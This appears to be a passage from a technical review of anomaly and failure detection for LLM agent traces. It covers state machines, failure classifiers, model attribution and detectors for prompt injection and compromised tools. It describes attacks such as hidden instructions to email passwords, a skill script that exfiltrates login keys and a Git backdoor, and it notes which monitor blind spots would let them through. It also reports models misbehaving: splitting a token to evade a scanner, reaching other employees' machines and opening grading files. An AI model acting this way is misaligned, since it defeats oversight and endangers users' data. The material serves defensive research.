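An engineer can reduce the text-filled log of an LLM agent to a short sequence of symbols from a small alphabet, much like a trace of system calls. Cho and colleagues studied 31,870 such sequences from twelve public data sets, covering software bugs, websites, desktop programs, phone apps and customer service, with alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols. For each data set, they built a state machine, a map of states and the steps that can follow each one, and used it to predict an agent's next step and whether its run would fail.

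### A state machine equivalent to a bigram model

The program first arranges the traces in a tree, where traces share a branch for as long as their symbols agree. It then merges all points that follow the same symbol into one state. In the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute", the points after the two searches become one state, with arrows to both edit and execute. Finally, the program drops any arrow that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

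Each state therefore stands for the last symbol, and the machine has one state per symbol plus a starting state, or 7 to 43 in total. The probability of each arrow is the probability of the next symbol given the last one, which is what a bigram model estimates. With the same smoothing, the two models agree to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve data sets, so they are practically equivalent for predicting the next step.

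On five of the data sets, a model that used only the frequency of each symbol had an average cross-entropy of 2.44 bits on held-out traces, while the state machine averaged 0.93 bits. RPNI, a classic algorithm for learning state machines, did worse than the frequency model, at 3.40 bits. On some data sets it produced tens of thousands of states, most of which occurred too rarely to give usable estimates.

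The best method, which also looked at the last seven symbols, reached 0.73 bits. Cho and colleagues say that neural networks came within 0.05 bits of it. On traces of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs, however, they report 0.51 bits for an LSTM and 0.69 for the best method. The two tests divided the data differently, but a gap that large suggests that longer context helps on these traces.

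### How much of the regularity is turn-taking

Cho and colleagues also measured the conditional entropy of three data sets, in bits:

| Data set | No context | One preceding symbol | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

(More context cannot raise the true conditional entropy, so the rise from 0.74 to 0.79 must come from the estimation.)

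For SWE-agent, most of the drop in entropy when the preceding symbol is known comes from the alternation between actions and outputs, so the researchers' conclusion that the preceding action mostly determines what an agent does next is too strong. Almost exactly half of SWE-agent's symbols record the output that comes back after each action. If actions and outputs alternated strictly and the actions were otherwise unrelated to each other, the entropy without context would consist of 1 bit for whether a symbol is an action or an output and 1.16 bits for the choice of action. Knowing the preceding symbol would remove the first part and leave 1.16 bits, close to the 1.06 that the researchers measured.

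The context must include at least two preceding symbols to contain the agent's previous action. Since the outputs add almost no uncertainty, the drop from 1.06 to 0.80 bits per symbol is a drop from about 2.1 to 1.6 bits per action. Knowing the previous action therefore reduces the uncertainty about the next one from roughly four equally likely options to three.

*AutoTool* (2025) reports a similar regularity, which it calls "tool usage inertia", and uses it to choose some tools from past statistics without calling the language model. It compares the conditional entropy with the maximum for that number of tools. The entropy is also low relative to this maximum when an agent uses a few tools most of the time, regardless of what came before.

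### Predicting failure from labelled runs

A trace replays perfectly if the state machine has an arrow for each of its steps. Almost all held-out traces replayed perfectly, whether the run had succeeded or failed, so replay alone predicted failure no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50). Failed runs mostly consist of the same pairs of steps as successful ones.

Cho and colleagues therefore trained a classifier. For each state, it used the number of visits, the message length, the error rate and some timing information. It also used the five surprise measures described earlier, such as the trace average and the highest surprisal. The last column of the table gives the result of a simpler classifier that used only the length of the trace and the entropy of its mix of symbols.

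| Data set | Traces | Symbols | AUROC, full classifier | AUROC, length and mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 1,824 | 42 | 0.941 | 0.725 |
| WebArena (websites) | 8,337 | 24 | 0.903 | 0.718 |
| ATBench (safety) | 1,000 | 14 | 0.894 | 0.555 |
| AgentNet (desktop) | 5,000 | 24 | 0.890 | 0.724 |
| tau2-bench airline | 800 | 17 | 0.864 | 0.625 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2,000 | 24 | 0.799 | 0.690 |
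| tau2-bench retail | 1,824 | 18 | 0.779 | 0.596 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 2,166 | 26 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 500 | 9 | 0.703 | 0.695 |

The full classifier was trained on runs labelled as successes or failures, or as safe or unsafe in ATBench. The table shows that failures resemble earlier failures closely enough for a classifier to recognise many of them. Because the classifier used labels, the table does not test unsupervised flagging, in which a detector is given only unlabelled past behaviour and flags whatever is surprising.

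Surprise also does not explain the 0.941, although Cho and colleagues attribute it to their surprise measures. The extra features include message lengths and error rates, which are not part of the symbol sequence. On ATBench, a classifier that used only symbol counts had an AUROC of 0.553, and one that compared the transitions of safe and unsafe runs reached about 0.70. The remaining gap to 0.894 comes from the extra features and a more powerful classifier.

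A comparison on SWE-agent shows the effect of each type of feature more clearly, because every version used the same simple classifier. Counts of single symbols gave an AUROC of 0.694 and counts of adjacent pairs gave 0.698, so the order of adjacent symbols added almost nothing. Summary statistics such as length and repetition gave 0.782, and combining them with the counts gave 0.793. The state-by-state features, which include message content, gave 0.813.

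One of the most useful features on SWE-agent was whether the run ended with the agent submitting its work, which can't be known earlier. The AUROC was 0.726 halfway through a run and 0.773 for complete runs in the same test.

The way the data was split probably makes these results look better than they would be on new tasks. Cho and colleagues shuffled the traces and kept a fifth for testing, and they don't mention keeping runs of the same task on the same side of the split. In the tau2-bench suites, four language models attempted the same tasks, so a classifier could score well by recognising tasks that are hard for all of them.

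Other failure predictors also depend on labels. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes PrefixGuard, which learns from the outcomes of past runs to predict from the first steps of a new run whether it will fail. The paper's own method uses more detailed labels that mark the first critical error the agent never corrected, so the steps before that error don't count as signs of failure.

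### Why the optimality result needs two models

Cho and colleagues prove that a score based on surprise is, in theory, the best possible test for failure. The proof assumes that successful and failed runs come from two different state machines with the same states, and that each step depends only on the current state. Let P⁺ be the probabilities in successful runs, P⁻ those in failed runs, and CE⁺ and CE⁻ the cross-entropies of a trace under each. For a trace of T steps:

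CE⁻ - CE⁺ = (1/T) × Σ log₂ [P⁺(step | state) / P⁻(step | state)]

The right-hand side is the average log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the success model fits the trace than the failure model does. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on the likelihood ratio catches at least as many failures as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

An anomaly detector usually has a model of successful runs but no model of failed ones. Suppose that after an edit, successful runs edit again half the time and search the code half the time, while failed runs edit again 95% of the time. Under the success model, every possible sequence of these choices scores 1 bit per step, so ten more edits in a row look normal. But each of those edits is 1.9 times as likely under the failure model, and all ten together are about 613 times as likely.

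The lemma applies to the total log-likelihood ratio, but the score divides that ratio by the length of the trace. The total and the score rank traces the same way only if all traces are equally long.

The theory did not help much on SWE-agent. Two scores based on separate transition tables for success and failure had AUROCs of 0.452 and 0.626. On SWE-smith, they did about as well as the state-by-state features, with 0.719 and 0.711. The weak results on SWE-agent are understandable, because the average divergence between the next-step probabilities of successful and failed runs was only 0.001, which is too small for even the best possible test of pairs of consecutive steps to separate them reliably.

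### What the transitions reveal without labels

The closest thing to a test of unsupervised detection uses artificial anomalies, which Cho and colleagues made by altering real traces. The state machines rejected a trace if even one arrow was missing. They rejected at least 99.9% of traces with shuffled symbols, and 93% to 100% of those with two neighbouring symbols swapped, depending on the data set. Deleting one symbol was harder to detect, with rejection rates from 98% down to 61% on the telecom suite. A skipped step, such as asking a customer for consent, is a realistic fault, and the resulting trace can pass if it keeps to the usual pairs of symbols.

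A second test used real failures and combined five measures that need no labels: rejected steps, unusual visits to states, an unusual ending, excess cycling and unusual length. The AUROC was 0.747 on SWE-agent and 0.653 on SWE-smith. None of the five measures was cross-entropy, so even this test does not show how well surprise alone would flag a failing agent.

Some data sets of agent runs consist mostly of failures, a problem that hardly arose with mail servers. The failure rate is 84% in the SWE-agent test runs and 87% in the WebArena runs. A detector trained on such runs without labels would learn that failure is normal, and might flag a success as anomalous.

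Building the baseline only from successful runs would avoid this, but someone would still have to identify those runs. On SWE-agent, a machine built from successful runs used only nine of the 25 states. The other 16 were rare variants of tool output that occurred only in failed runs. However, there were five times as many failed runs, so rare symbols had more chances to appear in them.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) learns from successful runs alone. It uses the language model's internal representations (the numbers inside the network as it produces each action) rather than symbols, and learns how they normally change during a run. In a failed run, it looks for the steps that depart from this pattern. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it locates the cause of a known failure, which is easier than deciding whether a run is failing.

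### A monitor that flags almost every run

Cho and colleagues designed the monitor mentioned earlier, which looks for cycling and for too few distinct states, to stop failing runs early. It also has a check for agents that stay in one state. On SWE-agent, it raised an alarm after 32% of the run on average, but flagging every run would have given a slightly better F1. The same comparison on the other suites is no more encouraging:

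| Suite | Flagged runs that failed | All runs that failed | F1, monitor | F1, flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 85.9% | 84.3% | 0.904 | 0.914 |
| tau2-bench airline | 76.0% | about 60% | 0.776 | about 0.75 |
| tau2-bench retail | 31.0% | about 33% | 0.409 | about 0.49 |
| SWE-smith | 16.0% | about 16% | 0.276 | about 0.28 |

(The approximate values follow from the published ratio between the first two columns.)

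The monitor did better than flagging every run only on the airline suite, and only slightly. On SWE-agent, it caught 95.5% of the failures, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 84% of the runs that went on to succeed. Stopping every flagged run would have saved 68% of the computation but cut off most of the successful runs.

F1 hides this because failures are so common. AUROC does not depend on how common they are. Features from the first quarter of a SWE-agent run predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.66, which is better than chance but too weak for automatic intervention.

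A stricter cycling rule is more promising. At the highest threshold Cho and colleagues tried, the rule flagged 11.3% of the failed SWE-agent runs and none of the successful ones. The test set contained only about 63 successes, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%.

These rules measure repetition, which average surprisal misses because loops are predictable. In Oderinwale's traces of coding agents, runs with long streaks of edits also failed more often. For an agent based on DeepSeek-V3, 80% of runs with at least five edits in a row failed, compared with 59% of runs without such a streak.

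However, a threshold on repetition does not transfer between kinds of work. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states about twice as often as successful ones. In WebArena, successful runs did so more often than failed ones, perhaps because finding something on a website involves going back and forth. And more than half of the failed SWE-agent runs did not get stuck. They were short and nearly always submitted a wrong answer.

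### One state machine for four models

The tau2-bench suites contain traces from four language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) that had the same tools and tasks. A single state machine built from all four models' traces perfectly replayed each model's held-out traces. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and instructions shape an agent's behaviour more than the language model does.

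Perfect replay is weak evidence that the models share transitions, because the machine had learnt from examples of every model it was tested on. A stricter test built the machine from one model's action sequences and replayed those of the others. On average, the machine could follow 96.2% of the steps on the airline suite, 97.2% on retail and 99.0% on telecom. The models therefore share nearly all of their frequent transitions.

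Models behave differently, and this affects failure prediction. When Cho and colleagues trained a failure classifier on one model and tested it on another, the average AUROC across the three suites was 0.786, compared with 0.877 when they trained and tested it on the same model. On the airline suite, AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.773, and the worst pair of models reached only 0.56.

### Recognising an agent by its habits

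Oderinwale asked the opposite question, whether someone could tell from a trace which agent had produced it. The data came from ten coding agents, each combining a language model with a scaffold (the program around the model that provides its tools, assembles its context and returns the results). Oderinwale merged frequent sequences of actions into longer units, and a classifier then attributed 85.7% of unseen traces to the right agent. The paper gives a chance level of 11.1%, which corresponds to nine agents rather than ten.

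This is compatible with perfect replay. Replay depends only on whether a transition ever occurs, while attribution can use how often it occurs. These are some of the transitions that best distinguished the agents:

| Agent | Transition | Overuse | Share of the agent's transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 in DARS | search, then create file | 31.6 times | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 in Moatless | edit, then submit | 15.7 times | 6.4% |
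| Claude 3.5 in Agentless | test, then test | 12.5 times | 11.1% |
| Claude 4 in SWE-agent | read, then read | 5.0 times | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o in SWE-agent | test, then edit | 3.3 times | 14.1% |

Any coding agent may read two files in a row, so a state machine would accept this step from all of them. But if this step makes up 60% of Claude 4's transitions and 12% of another agent's, each transition in a Claude 4 log gives an average of 0.94 bits of evidence for Claude 4. Ten independent transitions would give odds of roughly 700 to 1. In the terms used earlier, the two agents share an alphabet and a set of transitions, but the divergence between their probabilities is large.

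Scaffolds account for part of the 85.7%. Three of the agents each used a scaffold that no other agent used, and the classifier identified Agentless and Moatless almost perfectly. Agentless follows a fixed procedure, so its traces are always 13 steps long, and we learn nothing about Claude 3.5 from the classifier recognising them.

Claude 3.5 was also the only model that appeared in two scaffolds. Oderinwale compared the agents' mixes of actions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with nothing in common. The divergence between Claude 3.5's two scaffolds was 0.533, about the same as the 0.518 between generations of a model family. Changing the scaffold therefore changed behaviour about as much as changing the model generation, though a fixed procedure like Agentless is an extreme case.

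The other seven agents all ran in SWE-agent, so differences among them are better evidence about the models. The comparison still doesn't fully separate the models from the software they ran in, because the models date from different periods and may have used different versions of SWE-agent. The classifier often confused GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, and their F1 scores were only 0.20 to 0.30. These scores are hard to reconcile with 85.7% overall unless the classifier recognised nearly all the other agents perfectly.

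When Oderinwale kept all traces of a task on the same side of the train-test split, accuracy changed by only 0.7 percentage points, so repeated tasks do not explain the result. The classifier had learnt something about the agents that carried over to new tasks.

An anomaly-detection baseline is specific to one combination of model and scaffold. If a team replaces the model behind its coding agent, surprisal may rise on ordinary tasks even though the new model uses the same tools and works correctly.

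### Verifying the model behind a coding agent

Sometimes a change of model is itself the anomaly. A company that pays for access to one language model cannot see what runs on the provider's servers, and the provider or an intermediary could substitute another model. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this called LIDAR ("harness" is another word for scaffold). The customer runs the agent on a local machine and can therefore see its actions, but not the model.

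LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- The agent fixes a bug. One version tells it to run the tests before finishing, and the other leaves the decision to the agent.
- The agent runs some tests and fixes a bug. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error that has nothing to do with the code.
- The agent changes a function to match a written specification. In one version, an outdated test contradicts the specification.

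The six runs form one sample. LIDAR turns this sample into 272 numbers describing, for example, whether the agent tested after its last edit, whether it investigated the temporary error or simply retried, and how it reported its work. LIDAR then compares these numbers with those from 15 reference samples for each known model.

The researchers tested 24 models from eight families in three scaffolds. They collected separate references for each scaffold, which avoids confusing a scaffold's habits with a model's. LIDAR identified the right model for 91.4% of samples in OpenCode, 96.3% in mini-swe-agent and 98.9% in OpenHands. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Because the tasks and the scaffold were the same for every model, these results are stronger evidence than Oderinwale's that models have recognisable habits of their own.

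LIDAR identified the models from a combination of many features. In OpenCode, the most informative group of features typically supplied 12% of the evidence for a correct identification, and it took 25 groups to reach 80%. The order and organisation of the actions accounted for about 28% of the evidence. LIDAR also used the agent's written messages, which supplied some of the rest.

The task is harder when the customer may have no reference for the substitute model. Wang and colleagues used 16 models as references and four others as unknown substitutes. In OpenCode, LIDAR correctly identified and accepted 75.8% of the samples from reference models and wrongly accepted 15.0% of those from unknown ones. An honest provider would therefore fail about one audit in four if the customer relied on a single sample. The average of the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection was about 80% in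 all three scaffolds.

LIDAR still mostly worked when instructions hid the model's name or when the wording of its final answers was changed. The researchers did not test a provider that trains a cheaper model to imitate the advertised model's behaviour, or one that recognises the audit tasks and sends only those to the genuine model. They also assumed that one model handles the whole run, so they did not test a service that uses different models for different steps.

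## Case 7: attacks on tool-using LLM agents

An attacker who has no access to an LLM agent can still influence it through the text it reads. Tools return web pages, emails and database records, and an instruction hidden in one of these may lead the agent to do something its user never requested (prompt injection). An attacker who controls a tool can also make it return false data. A model of the agent's usual order of actions can detect either kind of attack only if the attack changes that order.

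Suppose a user asks an agent to email the minutes of a meeting to a colleague. The agent calls find_contact, read_file and send_email. In a second run, an attacker has taken over the contacts server, which returns the colleague's address with one letter changed. The agent calls the same three tools in the same order, sends the minutes to the attacker and reports success. Only one tool response and one argument differ between the two runs, so any model that scores only the sequence of tool names gives both traces the same surprisal.

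Suppose the attacker instead hides an instruction in the minutes, telling the agent to find the user's passwords and email those too. The agent then adds a call to search_files and a second send_email, and a bigram model might well assign these calls a low probability.

### Tool names and text in RAS-Eval

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much of the evidence of an attack is in the text of the calls. The main data set, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to external tools. The attacks changed both the arguments and the responses in 81.9% of the attacked sessions, only the responses in 11.1%, and only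 the arguments in 7.2%.

Zavrak represents each session as a graph in which each tool call is a node, linked to the calls just before and after it and to any call that appears to reuse part of its response. A graph neural network then combines the description of each call with those of its neighbours and classifies the whole session as benign or attacked.

Zavrak tried two ways of describing a call. The metadata version contains the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments (a number calculated from the text that does not reflect its meaning). The content version converts the arguments and the response into sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. These are the results on tasks that did not occur in training:

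| Description of the calls | Classifier | Uses links between calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph network | yes | 0.640 |
| Content | Graph attention network | yes | 0.891 |
| Content | GraphSAGE, another graph network | yes | 0.917 |
| Content | Neural network without a graph | no | 0.896 |
| Content | Logistic regression | no | 0.917 |
| Content | XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | no | 0.975 |

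(Zavrak lists the 0.640 under the graph attention network in one comparison and under GraphSAGE in another, but the gap is large in either case.)

The three classifiers without a graph received only the average and maximum of each number across a session's calls, so they had no information about order. The best of them still beat every graph network. Changed text is therefore enough to identify most of these attacks, and knowing which calls were adjacent added little.

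The experiment is a weaker test of direction because the links in Zavrak's graphs run both ways. The graphs show that two calls were adjacent but not which came first. The network would treat a session that reads a file and then sends an email the same as one that does so in the opposite order, whereas a bigram model would distinguish them.

### Tasks that recur in the test data

The metadata score of 0.640 comes from a task-disjoint split, which puts all sessions of a task in either the training data or the test data. When Zavrak split the sessions at random instead, the metadata score rose to 0.898, and the graph attention network's content score rose from 0.891 to 0.992.

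After a random split, a classifier can do well by recognising the task. Suppose one task has 5 benign sessions and 95 attacked ones, while another has 15 and 35. Each task uses its own set of tools, so the classifier can tell from the tool names that a session of the first task is more likely to be attacked, without having learnt what an attack looks like. The hash may also help, because benign sessions of the same task can repeat the same arguments and so produce the same hash value.

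The lower score applies to an agent that keeps receiving new tasks. The random split is closer to the case of an agent that does the same few jobs every day, since its baseline would contain those jobs. But Zavrak's classifier would then also need labelled attacks on each job, which few organisations have.

### What this implies for n-gram scores

Zavrak did not run an n-gram model on these sessions, and all of the classifiers learnt from labelled attacks, whereas an n-gram detector learns only from normal traces. The results are therefore indirect evidence about surprisal. One classifier had labels, tool names, response lengths and hashes but still scored only 0.640 on new tasks, which suggests that surprisal over tool names alone would not do much better. This score does not prove it, because the network ignored direction and its score varied a lot between three random splits (standard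 deviation 0.106).

Adding the text does not remove the need for labels either. In a separate test with the graph attention network and content features, Zavrak varied the share of the training labels that the network received. Some networks started from random weights, and others first learnt general patterns from benign sessions:

| Share of labels | Trained from scratch | First trained on benign sessions |
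|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.584 | 0.547 |
| 10% | 0.800 | 0.686 |
| 100% | 0.944 | 0.939 |

Learning from benign sessions first did not help at any of these levels. With 1% of the labels, both networks did only slightly better than chance, even though their input text contained the evidence. Other ways of learning from normal text might work better, but this one did not produce a detector that works without examples of attacks.

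The email with the wrong address would probably escape the content detectors too. In one test run, GraphSAGE caught 87% of the sessions with changed arguments and responses and 82% of those with only changed responses, but just 37% of the 57 with only changed arguments. Zavrak explains that replacing a single value, such as a file path, changes the embedding so little that it stays within the normal range. The wrong address differs from the right one by only one letter, which is an even smaller change.

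The content scores may also be too high. The benign sessions come from eight language models, but all the attacked sessions come from one, glm-4-flash, so a classifier could partly be recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify glm-4-flash among the benign sessions (AUROC 0.41). But there were too few benign glm-4-flash sessions to repeat the main test on that model alone, so writing style has not been ruled out as a partial explanation for the content scores.

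Even the best classifier, XGBoost, would raise too many false alarms to be used to block sessions automatically. It caught 92.7% of attacks but also flagged 7.1% of benign sessions.

On ATBench, the content features did much worse. Zavrak used 502 safe and 497 unsafe runs, most with only two or three tool calls. The best classifier, a random forest, reached an AUROC of 0.784, not far above the roughly 0.70 that Cho and colleagues got from labelled transitions alone. It caught 61% of the unsafe runs and flagged 21% of the safe ones. Zavrak attributes the difficulty to the short sessions and to attack text that differs only subtly from normal text.

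### Learning normal orders and conditions

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that checks the order and content of an agent's tool calls separately. The detector needs only the log of calls and responses from a gateway between the agent and its tools. One of the two test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of valid symptoms, asks which departments suit the patient, and then fetches a checklist from each department.

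TraceAegis learns from normal traces in three steps:

1. It gives each tool a level based on how early the tool occurs. Here, the symptom list is on the first level, the recommendation on the second and all the departments on the third.
2. It splits each trace into units that pass through the levels in order. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety produces one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry. The order in which the agent contacts the two departments no longer matters.
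3. A language model writes a rule for each kind of unit, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis first checks whether each unit of a new trace occurred in the baseline. This is a lookup in a table of known sequences, much like stide's, with no probabilities. If all the units are known, a language model checks whether the conditions match the rules. A trace that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the first check but fail the second.

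The second test agent submits purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal traces, 150 anomalies with an unseen order of calls, and 150 with a familiar order but the wrong content. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the numbers of anomalies caught were:

| Agent and type of anomaly | TraceAegis | DeepSeek-V3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, unseen order | 141 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
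| Clinic, wrong content | 148 of 150 | 113 of 150 |
| Purchasing, unseen order | 150 of 150 | 143 of 150 |
| Purchasing, wrong content | 130 of 150 | 84 of 150 |

For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unseen orders with each of the five language models tested. It caught between 64 and 130 content anomalies, depending on the model. This difference makes sense because an unseen order can be detected by checking it against a table, while judging the content takes a capable language model.

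These anomalies were easier to detect than many real attacks would be. The researchers produced unseen orders by giving the agents tasks outside their purpose, such as searching the disk for sensitive files, or by having tools return blunt instructions to ignore earlier commands. Both agents also follow a fixed workflow, so almost any extra tool call stands out. A simple table of tool-name n-grams might have caught most of these traces, but Liu's team did not test one.

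The published precision and recall imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal clinic traces (3%) and 21 in 300 normal purchasing traces (7%). The normal traces came from the same simulated agents as the baseline, so real use would probably produce more unfamiliar behaviour and more false alarms. TraceAegis also seems to have the usual trouble detecting loops, because a trace that repeats a familiar unit fifty times contains no unknown units.

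The researchers then tested TraceAegis on an agent that searches for security flaws at a technology company. The company's red team hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent fetched. In one attack, the agent wrote its report before running the final checks. In another, the steps stayed in the same order, but a web link in the code became a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 manipulated traces. Liu's team give no false-alarm rate for this test.

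### Averaged steps and ordered steps

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) begins with a method that ignores the order of steps. The method converts each step of an agent's plan into an embedding, averages the embeddings, and looks for plans whose average is unusual. As with surprisal, averaging dilutes a single wrong step. The best of three standard detectors reached an F1 of 0.69, while flagging every plan would have scored about 0.63. The other two, an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine (which learns a boundary around normal cases), scored 0.53 and 0.55.

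Trajectory Guard, the detector that Advani built next, reads the steps in order with a recurrent neural network and compresses them into 128 numbers. It learns to reconstruct the original steps from these numbers, and a large error suggests an unusual plan. It also learns to compare the numbers with an embedding of the user's task, to detect plans that belong to a different task. This raised F1 to 0.92.

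Some of the improvement may come from the task rather than the order of the steps, because the averaging detectors never received the task. When Advani trained the new network on only one of its two objectives, F1 on a validation set was 0.82 for comparing the plan with the task and 0.75 for reconstructing the steps. The reconstruction score is the closest to a test of order alone, and it is only slightly above the 0.69 for averaging, which came from a different test set and different embeddings. Advani did not shuffle the steps to see how much the score depended on their order.

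The training data were 5,752 normal plans, some of them plain-language commands for tasks such as banking and others structured tool calls. For the main test, Advani created synthetic anomalies by asking GPT-5 to insert one to three wrong steps into each normal plan. In one example, the agent closes the music app halfway through a request for music charts. Each anomaly is therefore longer than the plan it came from, and a real attacker would be unlikely to add steps that achieve nothing. Advani also chose the alarm threshold using GPT-5 anomalies made in the same way, and acknowledges a risk of circularity.

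Advani tested Trajectory Guard on external data, where it flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked traces from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal traces, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Trajectory Guard may also have reacted partly to log formats it had not seen in training. False-alarm rates can be high. Zavrak describes an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that raised false alarms on 66.7% of benign data.

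Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor. The language models that Advani used to judge the same plans took at least 557 milliseconds, though one of these models, Gemini Flash 1.5, was slightly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.95.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with four billion weights to find the first wrong step in a trace. Half of their 63,484 traces were normal and half were synthetic anomalies, which they made by altering one step and having a language model continue from there. The anomalies were mistakes, wasted steps and failures to stop, rather than attacks. Training raised the model's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous traces) from 70.4% to 81.8%, and the share of cases in which it located the error from 5.54% to 53.75%. The trained model can also detect the repetitive behaviour that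 average surprisal misses, but it learnt to do so from labelled examples.

### System calls beneath the agent's log

All these detectors depend on the log of tool calls, which can leave out most of what happens. If an agent runs a script, the log contains only the command that started it, not what the script did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts.

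Their example uses a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. An attacker adds an instruction to a citation-checking skill to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private login keys and then performs the expected check. The agent's log shows a single successful command, but the system calls show a program opening a private key and connecting to an unfamiliar host.

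AgentSpy applies fixed rules to individual system calls and does not predict sequences. The rules cover reading passwords and keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and connecting to hosts not on an approved list. Unlike the detectors of Forrest's group, AgentSpy keeps the file names and hosts, which these rules need.

Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five malicious scripts. They ran each task five times with the instruction to run the script and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction:

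| Type of attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Stealing data, destroying data, denial of service, malware | AgentSpy flagged all 14 attacks that the agent carried out |
| Backdoor | AgentSpy missed all 4 |
| No attack carried out | no alerts in 32 runs |

The backdoor script added the attacker's server to the project's settings for Git, a program that stores and shares versions of code. The agent changed a file it had permission to change and contacted nobody. The harm would come later, when someone sent code to that server. The researchers suggest adding a rule for new servers in the Git settings, but someone would have to think of this attack before writing that rule.

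There were no false alarms in 32 runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The 14 detections come from only four scripts. The rules would not catch the misaddressed email in the first example, because the agent reads a permitted file and contacts the usual mail server.

AgentSpy also compares repeated runs of the same task, again ignoring order. It measures how much two runs overlap in the commands they use, the files they open and the hosts they contact. A similarity of 1 means two runs used the same resources in the same proportions. Across 77 tasks, three runs of the same task with gpt-5.6-terra had an average similarity of 0.60, while sets that mixed two dissimilar tasks averaged 0.30.

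A similarity of 0.60 for identical instructions is rather low, and some of the variation is harmless. In one citation task, three runs passed every test, but one of them used web searches that the others did not. An n-gram model of an LLM agent's system calls would have to treat this kind of variation as normal. Sendmail was much easier to model because its work was narrow and repetitive.

Some of the variation did reveal misconduct. Two of the researchers read the AgentSpy reports on 88 combinations of task and language model in which all three runs had passed the tests. In 16 of them, the agent had done something unrelated to the task. In six of these, all with deepseek-v4-flash, it had opened the files used to grade its work. The researchers judged the runs themselves, using the similarity scores as a guide, so the finding does not show that an automatic score would have flagged them.

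### A monitor in use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitored whole runs during actual use. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model found ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, and OpenAI paused access to add safeguards.

In one case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and put them back together when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the complete token. OpenAI concludes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result.

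The new monitor reviews the whole run as it develops, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Pausing a session does less harm than ending it, much as pH's delays did less harm than killing a process.

OpenAI does not disclose how the monitor scores a run. The monitor may be a language model, a trained classifier, a set of rules or some combination. OpenAI does not mention n-grams, surprisal or any other sequence prediction. The monitor's stated purpose suggests that it judges what actions mean rather than how rare they are. A model of tool names would have had little evidence to use in the token example, because the disguise was in the code and not in the choice of tool.

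OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one miss, the model logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried to reach those of other employees, without a good reason. OpenAI gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and was still adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently a practical problem.
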